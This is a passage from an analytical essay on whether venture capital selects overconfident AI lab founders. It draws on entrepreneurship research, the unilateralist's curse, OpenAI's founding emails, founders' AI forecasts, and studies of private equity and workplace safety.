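Founders also select themselves before any investor sees them, because people who doubt their chances don't start companies. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated this with groups of 100 potential founders who were right about their own skill on average but often wrong individually. In their toughest market, only the most skilled 16 per cent could succeed. When people's estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with their true skill, fewer than two in a hundred entered. Of those entrants, 93 per cent had overrated themselves and 38 per cent failed.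 Even when people tended to underrate themselves heavily, 81 per cent of entrants had overrated themselves.

This is a serious problem for surveys like Cooper's, which cover only people who went ahead. Such surveys can't distinguish founders who are naturally overconfident from founders whose errors just happened to favor going ahead. The founders are just as wrong either way, though, and their errors are what matter for safety. Hogarth and Karelaia expect the errors to be especially large after a technological change, when people are least sure how their skills will apply. The first companies to train very capable AI models fit that description well.

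A founder who overrates their chance of business success, as in the example, may still be realistic about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Li (2024) tested people on forecasting baseball, solving reasoning puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from one task to another. Overprecision might be more stable, depending on how researchers measure it. Investors who choose founders for their high hopes may therefore not affect safety decisions much. Investors who choose founders for their certainty could have more effect, because that certainty might also lead the founders to stop testing too soon.

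### What investors reward

The selection effect matters in practice only if investors favour confident founders. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) studied 1,139 videos, most about a minute long, from start-ups that had applied to five leading US accelerators between 2010 and 2019. An accelerator invests a small fixed sum in very young companies and helps them develop.

Software scored the speakers' faces ten times a second for emotions such as happiness and anger. It also rated their tone of voice and counted their positive, negative and warm words. Hu and Ma combined these scores into a single measure of positivity. A team that was one standard deviation more positive was about three percentage points more likely to get funding, compared with a typical chance of about 8.5 per cent. The result held when they took account of the founders' education and experience. UBC Sauder, Hu's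 business school, says that smiling for ten more seconds in a one-minute video, for example, raises the chance of investment by about 15 per cent.

Hu and Ma followed the start-ups that got funding and found no link between a team's positivity and better results in employment, survival or later fundraising. Many of the positive features were associated with worse results. If investors had given positivity its proper weight, the positive teams they funded should have done at least as well as the others. Hu and Ma's preferred explanation is that investors set a lower bar for positive teams.

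In an experiment, Hu and Ma also had MBA students watch ten of the pitches and try to pick good investments. The students preferred the positive teams too. Hu and Ma attribute 82 per cent of that preference to a mistaken belief that these teams were more likely to succeed, and the rest to the students simply liking them.

Positivity is different from overconfidence, because a cheerful founder can still make accurate forecasts. The videos also provide some evidence against the critics. VoxEU's *Persuading investors* reports that teams that discussed their own ability or competitiveness were less likely to get funding. Investors may also become suspicious of too much enthusiasm. Georgia Tech's *Entrepreneurs' Excitement and Enthusiasm* describes another study of pitches, in which showing a high peak of joy helped founders raise money, but sustaining it for too long made them less likely to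 succeed.

Some older studies are closer to the critics' claim. Hogarth and Karelaia cite research in which venture capitalists looked for self-confidence, among other qualities, in a founder. In a 1987 study, the founder's "desire for success" mattered most in their judgements, while competence in the field made no significant difference. The founders with the strongest desire for success tended to do worse.

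Investors can also be overconfident in their own judgement, which would make them less likely to discount a founder's claims. Hogarth and Karelaia report a 2001 study by Andrew Zacharakis and Dean Shepherd in which 96 per cent of 51 venture capitalists overestimated how well they could predict which ventures would succeed. The more overconfident investors made less accurate predictions. Hogarth and Karelaia advise venture capitalists to back a less confident founder occasionally, partly to test whether their way of choosing works.

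None of these investors was deciding whether to fund an AI lab. The accelerators invested at most $150,000 in each company, so they had little reason to spend weeks checking it. A firm that plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars can interview former colleagues and hire experts. But Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had no product when they raised money, so their investors had little to examine apart from the founders. Those founders included Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whose strong records at OpenAI were much better evidence than a cheerful video, at least of their ability to build capable models.

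### When any one lab can act

A confident person can have too much influence even if nobody selects them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides using their own estimate of how much good it would do. The person with the highest estimate acts first. As more people gain the ability to act, it becomes more likely that one of them will overestimate the benefit enough to act when they shouldn't, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

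Suppose five labs could each release a kind of model that would do more harm than good. Its true value to the world is −1 on some scale, and each lab estimates that value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. Any one lab has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the model would do good. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake and releases the model is 58 per cent with five labs and 82 per cent with ten.

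If the five labs released the model only when at least three voted for it, the chance of release would fall to 3 per cent. A good model, with a true value of +1, would still win a majority 97 per cent of the time. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to the group, or demand a higher estimate before acting alone.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would decide. Five equally fallible overseers, each with a veto, would block the good model 58 per cent of the time. Adding more people with vetoes makes this mistake more likely, though someone who fears an irreversible disaster may accept that.

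Real labs tend to make the same errors because they hire each other's staff, read the same research and run similar tests. This makes it less likely that a single lab will be much more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that most will be wrong together, in which case a vote wouldn't help. An optimistic lab might also have better evidence than the others. The curse gives it a reason to check with them before acting, but that is hard if the evidence is a trade secret.

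Each lab that venture money adds is another chance for someone to underestimate a danger. This would be true even if investors chose founders at random. If they favour people who are generally overconfident, the new labs will also be more likely than average to make that mistake. Google and Meta can start labs without investors, but far fewer companies could pay for a lab out of their own profits than there are people who would like to start one.

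### Overconfidence after the money arrives

Founders may also become overconfident after investors have chosen them. *The cognitive perspective* (2017) points out that researchers have not settled whether founders already think differently before they start a company or begin to as they run one. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure the same people before they raised money and again after they succeeded or failed.

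Yang and colleagues' work in Utah at least shows how owners can stay overconfident for years. The typical owner remembered having made no error in past forecasts. The researchers then sent one group monthly reminders of its real errors, but the reminders did not reduce overconfidence. In that group, the owners who overestimated most now tended to blame their disappointing results on causes outside the firm. Founders of very successful companies have fewer disappointing results to explain.

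Another group had to describe what made their business unique, form hypotheses about it and then test them. Owners who put more effort into the testing overestimated less. Those who put more effort into describing what made their business unique became less sure that their forecasts were precise, but the forecasts became more inflated. Founders who are raising money have to explain repeatedly why their company is special, so fundraising itself may raise their expectations, regardless of which founders investors choose.

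There are good reasons to doubt that findings about small businesses apply to AI labs. The typical Utah firm had two employees besides its founder, and the typical owner in Cooper's study had invested a little over $20,000. High-technology firms survive more often than shops do, so a confident technology founder is less likely to be wrong than a confident shopkeeper. Many AI founders are also scientists, who have spent years learning to test their ideas, and testing helped the owners in Utah.

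But scientific training helps only when there are results to learn from. The Utah owners found out every month whether they had been right about their revenue, and those with at least seven years in business were still too hopeful. A lab's leaders get similar feedback about sales and how well their models perform, but very little about rare disasters, because even a careless lab will usually go years without causing one.

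## Founders' belief in their own judgement at AI labs

The people who run AI labs learn little from experience about rare disasters, so their belief that they should be building the technology rests largely on argument. Several of them think AI could do terrible harm. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superhuman AI would kill everyone, quote both men in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

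Founders who hold such views usually defend their work with some version of this argument:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The outcome depends on who leads.
3. We are more careful than the others.
4. Our joining the race does more good than it does harm by speeding the race up.
5. We will see serious danger in time and stop.

Elon Musk gave a much shorter version of this argument in June 2025 to explain why he was building AI himself. He had concluded that AI was coming whether or not he worked on it, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to take part. This explains why Musk would want a lab, but other people benefit only if his lab makes the outcome safer.

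The full argument depends on numbers that founders have to guess. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without their lab. They expect a one in three chance of taking the lead, and they think the risk would then be 10 per cent. Their arrival makes the other labs hurry, so the risk is 22 per cent if another lab leads. The overall risk is then 18 per cent, so joining has reduced it by two percentage points.

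Suppose the founders have overrated their own care, and the risk if they lead is really 16 per cent. The overall risk is then 20 per cent again, so they have not reduced it, even though they are more careful than their competitors. If their arrival also raises the risk from the others to 25 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22 per cent.

### Would it happen anyway?

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it. Altman's case was reasonable, since Google would have carried on without OpenAI. It had bought DeepMind the year before and could fund its research from advertising profits.

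Even if somebody will eventually build the technology, one lab's absence could matter by delaying it. A two-year delay would give safety researchers two more years to work. The claim that somebody will build it anyway also becomes truer as more people act on it. A researcher at OpenAI can say that the lab would continue without them, but it couldn't if everyone who thought so left.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who truly feared the race would at least propose an international treaty. They suspect the usual reply, that China would otherwise build the technology first, is an excuse, because people didn't say this when OpenAI began. The emails partly support them, since Altman named only Google in his 2015 message. But in July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change OpenAI's structure. Several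 labs have called for common limits since then, so this criticism applies more to the labs' early years than to 2026.

### Does it matter who leads?

A careful leader can use its lead to take precautions, as in the race model, and can show other labs that those precautions are practical. The best objection comes from Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, who wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". If nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, a careful lab will lose control of it too.

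Who leads matters more if the AI does what its owner wants, because the owner could then use it to dominate everyone else. Musk seems to have feared this most at the beginning. He wrote in February 2016 that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Founders can therefore want to lead because they fear either accidents or someone else's power, but a lab that is good at preventing accidents isn't necessarily a safe place to concentrate power.

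### Does joining speed up the race?

OpenAI was competing hard from its first day, when it was a nonprofit with no investors. On 11 December 2015, hours before the public announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind would make large counter-offers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people.

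Musk also advised his colleagues to overestimate competitors rather than underestimate them. This is sensible advice for one company, but if every lab follows it, each will believe the race is closer than it is and feel less able to take precautions.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be "making things worse". He thought OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google and was giving Google ideas for free by publishing its research.

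The founders' best defence of starting another lab is that it can improve the others. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, according to Nolan, and it hopes to make labs compete on safety. Nobody can test whether this worked, because that would require comparing the last decade with one in which Anthropic didn't exist. In Gan's model, a fourth lab makes catastrophe more likely if it is only as careful as the other three, so a newcomer has to be more careful than they are just to cancel out the harm of joining.

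### Will they see the danger in time?

OpenAI and Anthropic each cancelled or restricted a model in 2026 after worrying test results. Both labs release models often, so each model is usually only somewhat more capable than the last, which gives the labs a chance to notice problems while they are still small.

Anthropic's warnings to shareholders are less reassuring. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company as saying it may not notice that its progress has sped up sharply "until after it has occurred". The company also says that a flaw in one Claude model could pass into later ones and become difficult to find. Legal caution may explain the wording, though.

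But Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, the company would have the least warning of danger when it had the most to lose by stopping.

### Labs founded on distrust of other labs

Founders have repeatedly started labs because they didn't trust the existing ones. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders were neglecting safety and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some of them also cited personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left to co-found Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

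These labs can't all be the most careful, but each could be more careful than the one its founders left. OpenAI could be safer than Google, for example, and Anthropic safer than OpenAI. In that case, the founders were right about themselves. However, the older lab carries on after each split, with one more competitor and fewer of the people who worried most about safety. Even if each group of founders was right to distrust its former colleagues, together they could produce a faster race and weaker safeguards at the labs they left.

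When planning OpenAI in June 2015, Altman proposed giving its researchers shares in other start-ups, so that their financial rewards would be "uncorrelated to what they build". This was meant to reduce conflicts of interest. Ten years later, current and former staff were selling billions of dollars of OpenAI shares.

In 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". But some of the precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic now promise depend on what their competitors do. xAI soon dropped its public benefit status.

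The founders may have been sincere about each of these plans, but they may have misjudged how careful they would be once they had customers, thousands of employees and a close competitor. Anyone founding a lab today to be safer than Anthropic also has to predict their own behaviour before facing those pressures.

### Who would control the technology

OpenAI's founders also came to distrust each other, but at first Altman and Musk agreed on who should control the technology. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own it and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. That group never took charge, but neither Altman nor Musk seems to have asked why those five should decide for everyone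 else.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and would have to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own most of its shares. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He said the board would grow to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

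Sutskever and Brockman didn't want to depend on that promise. On 20 September 2017 they told Musk that his structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared that fear. They saw no sense in building a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. In the same message they told Altman they couldn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

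They also criticised themselves, writing that they had avoided thinking about what would happen if they succeeded, because it seemed "so hubristic". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

A few days earlier, Musk had assured Sutskever that sensible directors almost never have a real battle decided by one vote. The November 2023 vote to dismiss Altman was such a battle, because it would have failed without Sutskever's support.

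OpenAI chose and published these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they may make him look worse than a complete record would. The trial didn't settle whose account of the founders' motives was right. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the verdict was advisory, and quotes Microsoft's statement that the jury had dismissed the claims as "untimely", meaning Musk had sued too late.

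### How accurate their forecasts have been

We can also test founders' judgement by comparing their dated forecasts with what happened. Sutskever made several in July 2017, when he asked Musk for more computing power. He wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and convincing chatbots should exist.

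None of this had clearly happened by July 2020. ChatGPT arrived more than two years after his deadline, and AI's successes in programming contests and on open mathematical problems came later still. Robotics still isn't completely solved. He also thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. Anthropic alone has to pay about seven times that for computing in the year starting in September 2026.

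But Sutskever was right that neural networks, the simple learning systems behind today's AI, already worked, and that enough computing power would lead researchers to the missing ideas. These claims were more important than the dates, and OpenAI bet the company on them before most people accepted them.

Other founders' forecasts show a similar pattern. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* lists many of them. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives Altman four out of ten for his forecast about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

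| Founder | Date | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | December 2018 | He hoped OpenAI's models would write short stories and hold a good conversation in 2019 | Half right: the stories came in 2019, ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Altman | November 2023 | AGI could arrive by 2025 | Missed, though he said only "could" |
| Altman | September 2024 | Very advanced AI might be "a few thousand days" away | Open until the early 2030s |
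| Altman | January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Half right: the agents came, but their effect was small that year |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | Missed, but perhaps true by March 2026 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
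| Musk | November 2024 | AGI by 2026 and superintelligence by 2029 | Open, with less than a month left for AGI |
| Hassabis | 2023 | AGI within five to ten years | Open until 2028 to 2033 |

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code was informative even though it missed its deadline. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* generously read it as a claim about Anthropic alone and concluded that it was still untrue seven months later. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast, expecting it to look ridiculous, but concluded that AI might well be writing 90 per cent of new code by then, partly because people were using AI to create programs that nobody would otherwise have written. The change came several months later than Amodei forecast, but many programmers had not expected it at all.

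Five of the nine forecasts have reached their deadlines. Two were half right and three missed, for a score of 20 per cent if half-right forecasts count as half. The State of AI Report, which has published yearly forecasts since 2018, scored 57 per cent by the same method on 69 forecasts. That comparison is unfair to the founders, because people remember and collect bold statements, especially wrong ones. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists only misses. Its 44 entries include 6 from Musk, 2 each from Altman and Amodei, and 3 from Yudkowsky, one of their strongest critics.

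Outsiders have made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its forecaster's careful predictions from January 2026, about how long a software task AI could complete, was already clearly too conservative by early March. Sceptics did better in 2025. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of that year.

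*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that Hassabis gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by 2030, which is close to the forecasting site Metaculus's even chance by 2033. On this evidence, Musk has been badly overconfident about dates, and Altman and Amodei somewhat overconfident. Hassabis has shown no measurable overconfidence, because none of his deadlines in the table has passed.

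### Forecasts about safety

Overestimating how fast AI will improve is less worrying than overestimating how fast researchers will make it safe. The first mistake gives people a reason to prepare early, while the second gives them a reason not to, because they expect safety problems to disappear soon.

Two of the early emails contain forecasts of this second kind. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, such as a picture of a panda that it labels as a gibbon. Brockman wrote six months later that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety within three years, at least in broad strokes.

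Attackers can still fool AI models with specially designed inputs, and safety is not solved either, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon made clear. The capability forecasts mostly came true late, whereas the forecasts that these two problems would be solved have not come true. Two forecasts from one lab are a small sample, but errors like these would make founders wrongly confident that they will be ready in time.

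Founders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are much harder to score. If Amodei says 10 to 25 per cent and no catastrophe happens, he may still have been right. The estimates do suggest that founders aren't too sure about everything. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", a range so wide that he was close to admitting he didn't know. Musk was certain in December 2018, when he told OpenAI that its chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI then raised billions, as he had said it must, so nobody can say whether he was right.

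### Why people build what they fear

Founders may be sincere and uncertain. This would explain why they warn the public about their own product, and why Anthropic's founders left a leading lab to start a new one. Founders who put the risk at 20 per cent would have a reason to take part if they believed it would be 25 per cent without them. It is harder to explain why people this uncertain about the outcome have been so confident that they should be in charge.

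Money and status explain the fights over control better than the founders' belief in their own judgement does. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner because they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". OpenAI says Musk told them he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. But Musk later turned down shares in OpenAI's for-profit company several times, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their stakes. A wish for importance explains these choices better than greed does, since someone can give away a fortune and still be the person who built AGI.

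Yudkowsky and Soares think both explanations leave out an ordinary human habit. Enthusiastic inventors have often harmed themselves. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the petrol additive he insisted was safe. In their account, people in a young field get used to enormous risks, fall in love with hopeful ideas they can't easily test, and discuss human extinction without really imagining it. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

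They compare AI labs with engineers who design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lowest figure is 10,000 times higher, and the harm would be far greater. Founders can reply, as they can to the comparison with nuclear reactors, that other labs would continue without them.

This account fits the founders' calm tone and their willingness to continue for years despite risks that would horrify most engineers, but it explains the fights over shares and titles less well. It also rests on a guess about what people feel, and on examples that Yudkowsky and Soares chose because the inventors came to harm. Many other inventors overestimated the danger or handled it well. If the habit is as common as Yudkowsky and Soares say, it weakens the case against venture capital, because Valier and Midgley were reckless without venture funding.

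### Did money cause the belief?

OpenAI's founders trusted their own judgement long before they had shareholders. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a magazine's fact checker that OpenAI would always take "the action that is likely to most strongly benefit the world". He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

Two months earlier, an outsider had warned Musk that making AI research freely available could increase the danger. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. Their answer relied on OpenAI to recognise when it should become less open.

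One of the strongest replies to the critics is that venture investors can't have caused confidence that came before their investment. This reply has limits, because donors can reward confidence just as investors do, and OpenAI was still asking for money as a nonprofit. Sutskever sent his hopeful forecasts to Musk, its main donor, in a message that asked for far more computing power, and Brockman's claim about solving safety came in a plan for expansion.

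Some of the founders were also familiar with venture capital. Altman was running Y Combinator, an accelerator that had funded hundreds of start-ups, and Musk had built several companies with investors' money. Both had been rewarded for bold predictions before OpenAI existed. But scientists such as Sutskever and Hassabis, who had a different background, also believed they could build AGI, so this can't be the whole explanation.

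Money has affected how far founders could act on their belief in their own judgement. In January 2018 Brockman reported "very large appetite for investments" among people who thought AGI might arrive within ten years, but only some appetite for donations. By March, Altman was working on a deal for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI, wrote that the companies seemed willing to invest just to get access. Karpathy had warned that investors in a for-profit OpenAI might push it too hard "in the wrong directions". So even if a founder's confidence came before the money, it could do more harm afterwards, because investors paid for decisions that donors could not have afforded.

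### Votes that shield founders

Founders who fear pressure from investors can protect themselves by keeping most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, and Musk has extra votes at SpaceX. Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of Anthropic before it listed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Shareholders who wanted faster growth could have taken control from him and his colleagues if the founders had no supervoting shares. These shares let the founders refuse to rush a model and still keep their jobs.

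The same votes also protect founders who are wrong. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote, Lichtenberg reports. That would keep shareholders from forcing an early release, but also from replacing a chief executive who ignored a danger, as pension funds with shares in the whole economy might want to do. According to Nolan, Anthropic also listed Amodei's personal reputation among the risks to its business, which gives directors a commercial reason to hesitate before contradicting him in public.

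On average, investors haven't suffered from share structures that keep founders in control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares in technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. Shares in companies with a single class did slightly worse than comparable shares. The most promising companies can insist on founder control, so founder control may not have caused the difference. Shareholder returns also don't measure harm to anyone else.

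Anthropic's founders can at least check each other, because they decide by majority how to cast their votes. Suppose each of the seven has a one in five chance of wrongly supporting a chief executive about to make a disastrous mistake. A majority would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time if they judged independently, but 20 per cent of the time if they always thought alike. They are probably somewhere in between, since they left the same company together over the same worry and two of them are brother and sister.

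In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman described Altman as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and admitted that they were much worse at standing up to Musk. Founders who rely on each other for correction need colleagues who are willing to disagree and have enough power to affect decisions. For one weekend in November 2023, Sutskever had both the will and the power to oppose Altman, but by the Monday he had signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

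## Evidence from other industries and from labs funded in other ways

Emails and board votes show how a few founders behaved, but not how they would have behaved with different owners. To find that out, researchers need to compare many organisations that do the same work, some of which change owners while others don't. There are too few AI labs for this, but other industries have thousands of workplaces, and their owners change often.

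### Deaths in nursing homes

Unlike venture funds, private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit a few years later. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when these funds bought nursing homes in the United States. The study covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity funds bought 1,674. It followed 4.2 million patients whose short stays were covered by Medicare, the government's insurance for older people.

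The researchers counted deaths during a stay or in the 90 days after it. In a simple comparison, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points after a buyout, about 2 per cent of its usual level. But the homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would have hidden some of the harm. The researchers therefore compared patients who lived at different distances from a private equity home. Most patients go to a home near where they live, and how close they live to a private equity home has little to do with how ill they are. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11 per cent. Judging from these figures, about 15 in 100 patients would have died anyway, so the increase is one or two more deaths per hundred.

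Staffing may explain part of the increase. Nursing assistants do most of the daily care, and homes cut their hours by 3 per cent after a buyout, though they employed more registered nurses. Lower-risk patients suffered most. The funds chose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes they passed over.

This happened in a market where the government provides about three quarters of a typical nursing home's revenue and frail patients can't easily judge their care. The parallel with AI is worrying because a company that pays for an AI model can't easily judge whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, and the company would bear little of the harm.

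But venture investors usually own a minority of a lab's shares and bring in cash, whereas private equity funds take control of nursing homes and load them with debt. The homes' interest payments rose by more than 200 per cent after buyouts, and care declined mainly in the homes that owed the most. Anthropic's computing contracts are the closest equivalent to those debts at any lab.

Gupta and colleagues cite another study, by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing at nursing homes with many competitors and reduced it at those with few. In the race model, by contrast, competition makes everyone less careful. The difference may be that families can see how many nurses a home has, whereas customers can't see how well a lab prevents rare disasters.

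### Buyouts that made work safer

Private equity seems to have had the opposite effect on factories, shops and warehouses. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) studied buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

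Before the buyouts, these workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. The rate then fell by 0.74 to 1.00 injuries relative to the other workplaces, or 11.1 to 15.0 per cent. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Government inspectors also found fewer violations on unannounced visits, which suggests that the fall wasn't only due to companies reporting fewer injuries.

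Executives told the researchers that their new owners collected more information and watched operations more closely. The owners probably gained from lower injury rates, because companies whose rates fell further were more likely to go public again, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

The improvement was larger at companies that had been followed by many analysts or owned by investors who traded often. Cohn and colleagues cautiously suggest that leaving the stock market freed managers from pressure for quick results. They found no clear pattern after buyouts of already private companies, which fits this explanation.

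A profit-seeking owner can therefore make a dangerous business safer, at least when accidents cost the company money and are frequent enough to count. The same reasons would lead a lab's investors to want fewer product faults, but not to spend much on preventing rare disasters. The buyout funds also controlled the companies they bought, so they could order changes that a lab's investors could only request.

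### Injuries and profit forecasts

Analysts forecast listed companies' quarterly profits, and a company's shares can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. eBay's shares dropped 22 per cent after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied whether pressure to meet profit forecasts makes work more dangerous. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the profits of 868 US companies and identified those that had just met or barely beaten their forecasts. Earlier research had found such companies more likely to have done something unusual to reach the target. Their injury rates were roughly 12 per cent higher than other companies', according to the researchers' summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative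 Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent.

Among companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees had produced more, perhaps by working faster or longer. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

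A private lab has no quarterly forecast to meet, but it may have promised its investors a certain level of growth before the next funding round. Its managers could then shorten a test to meet that target, as a factory manager skips a training day to meet a forecast. The results on unions and government contracts suggest that outsiders can offset this pressure by penalizing carelessness. Governments, which buy a lot of AI, could do so by refusing to buy from careless labs.

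Caskey and Ozel found an association, which is weaker evidence than a change in the same workplace after a sale. A sudden rush of orders, for example, could tire a company's workers and help it narrowly beat its forecast, without any pressure from shareholders.

### Drug companies with only one drug

In the studies above, owners may press managers to take risks. Small drug companies show that managers can also take poor gambles against their owners' interests. Guedj and Scharfstein's *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. A new drug goes through a small trial that mainly tests safety, a larger one that also tests whether it works, and a very large final trial. The researchers compared established companies with early-stage ones, which had not yet developed a successful drug and typically had only one or two in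 trials.

| | Established companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with a lot of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that went on to a second trial within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients in the second trial whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs in a second trial that went on to a final one | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Early-stage companies continued developing more of their drugs, and those drugs did worse. Guedj and Scharfstein think the managers were reluctant to give up their only promising project because they might lose their company or find their expertise no longer useful. They note that managers who were simply too optimistic would make the same choices.

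Companies with little cash behaved much more like the established ones, probably because they had to persuade investors to pay for the next trial. Here investors acted as a check on managers, and companies with plenty of cash didn't face it. This doesn't fit the critics' first argument, that investors push labs into risk. It fits the second better, because the companies that carried on with the weakest drugs had enough money to ignore everyone else.

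An AI lab that has raised billions for one approach could have the same problem. Its leaders may keep going after discouraging safety results because they have no other project and nobody can cut off their funding. But there are two important differences. First, every company in the study was publicly traded, so none was a private venture-backed start-up. Second, regulators won't let a company sell a drug without good results from large trials, so a weak drug mostly wastes money, while no US law yet requires comparable trials of an AI model.

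### How the labs compare

If venture money were the main cause of weak safety at AI labs, Google DeepMind and Meta, which don't rely on it, should be more careful than their competitors. The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a lab tests for dangerous abilities and whether it protects people who report problems. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades in each area, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0, and then averaged the six areas.

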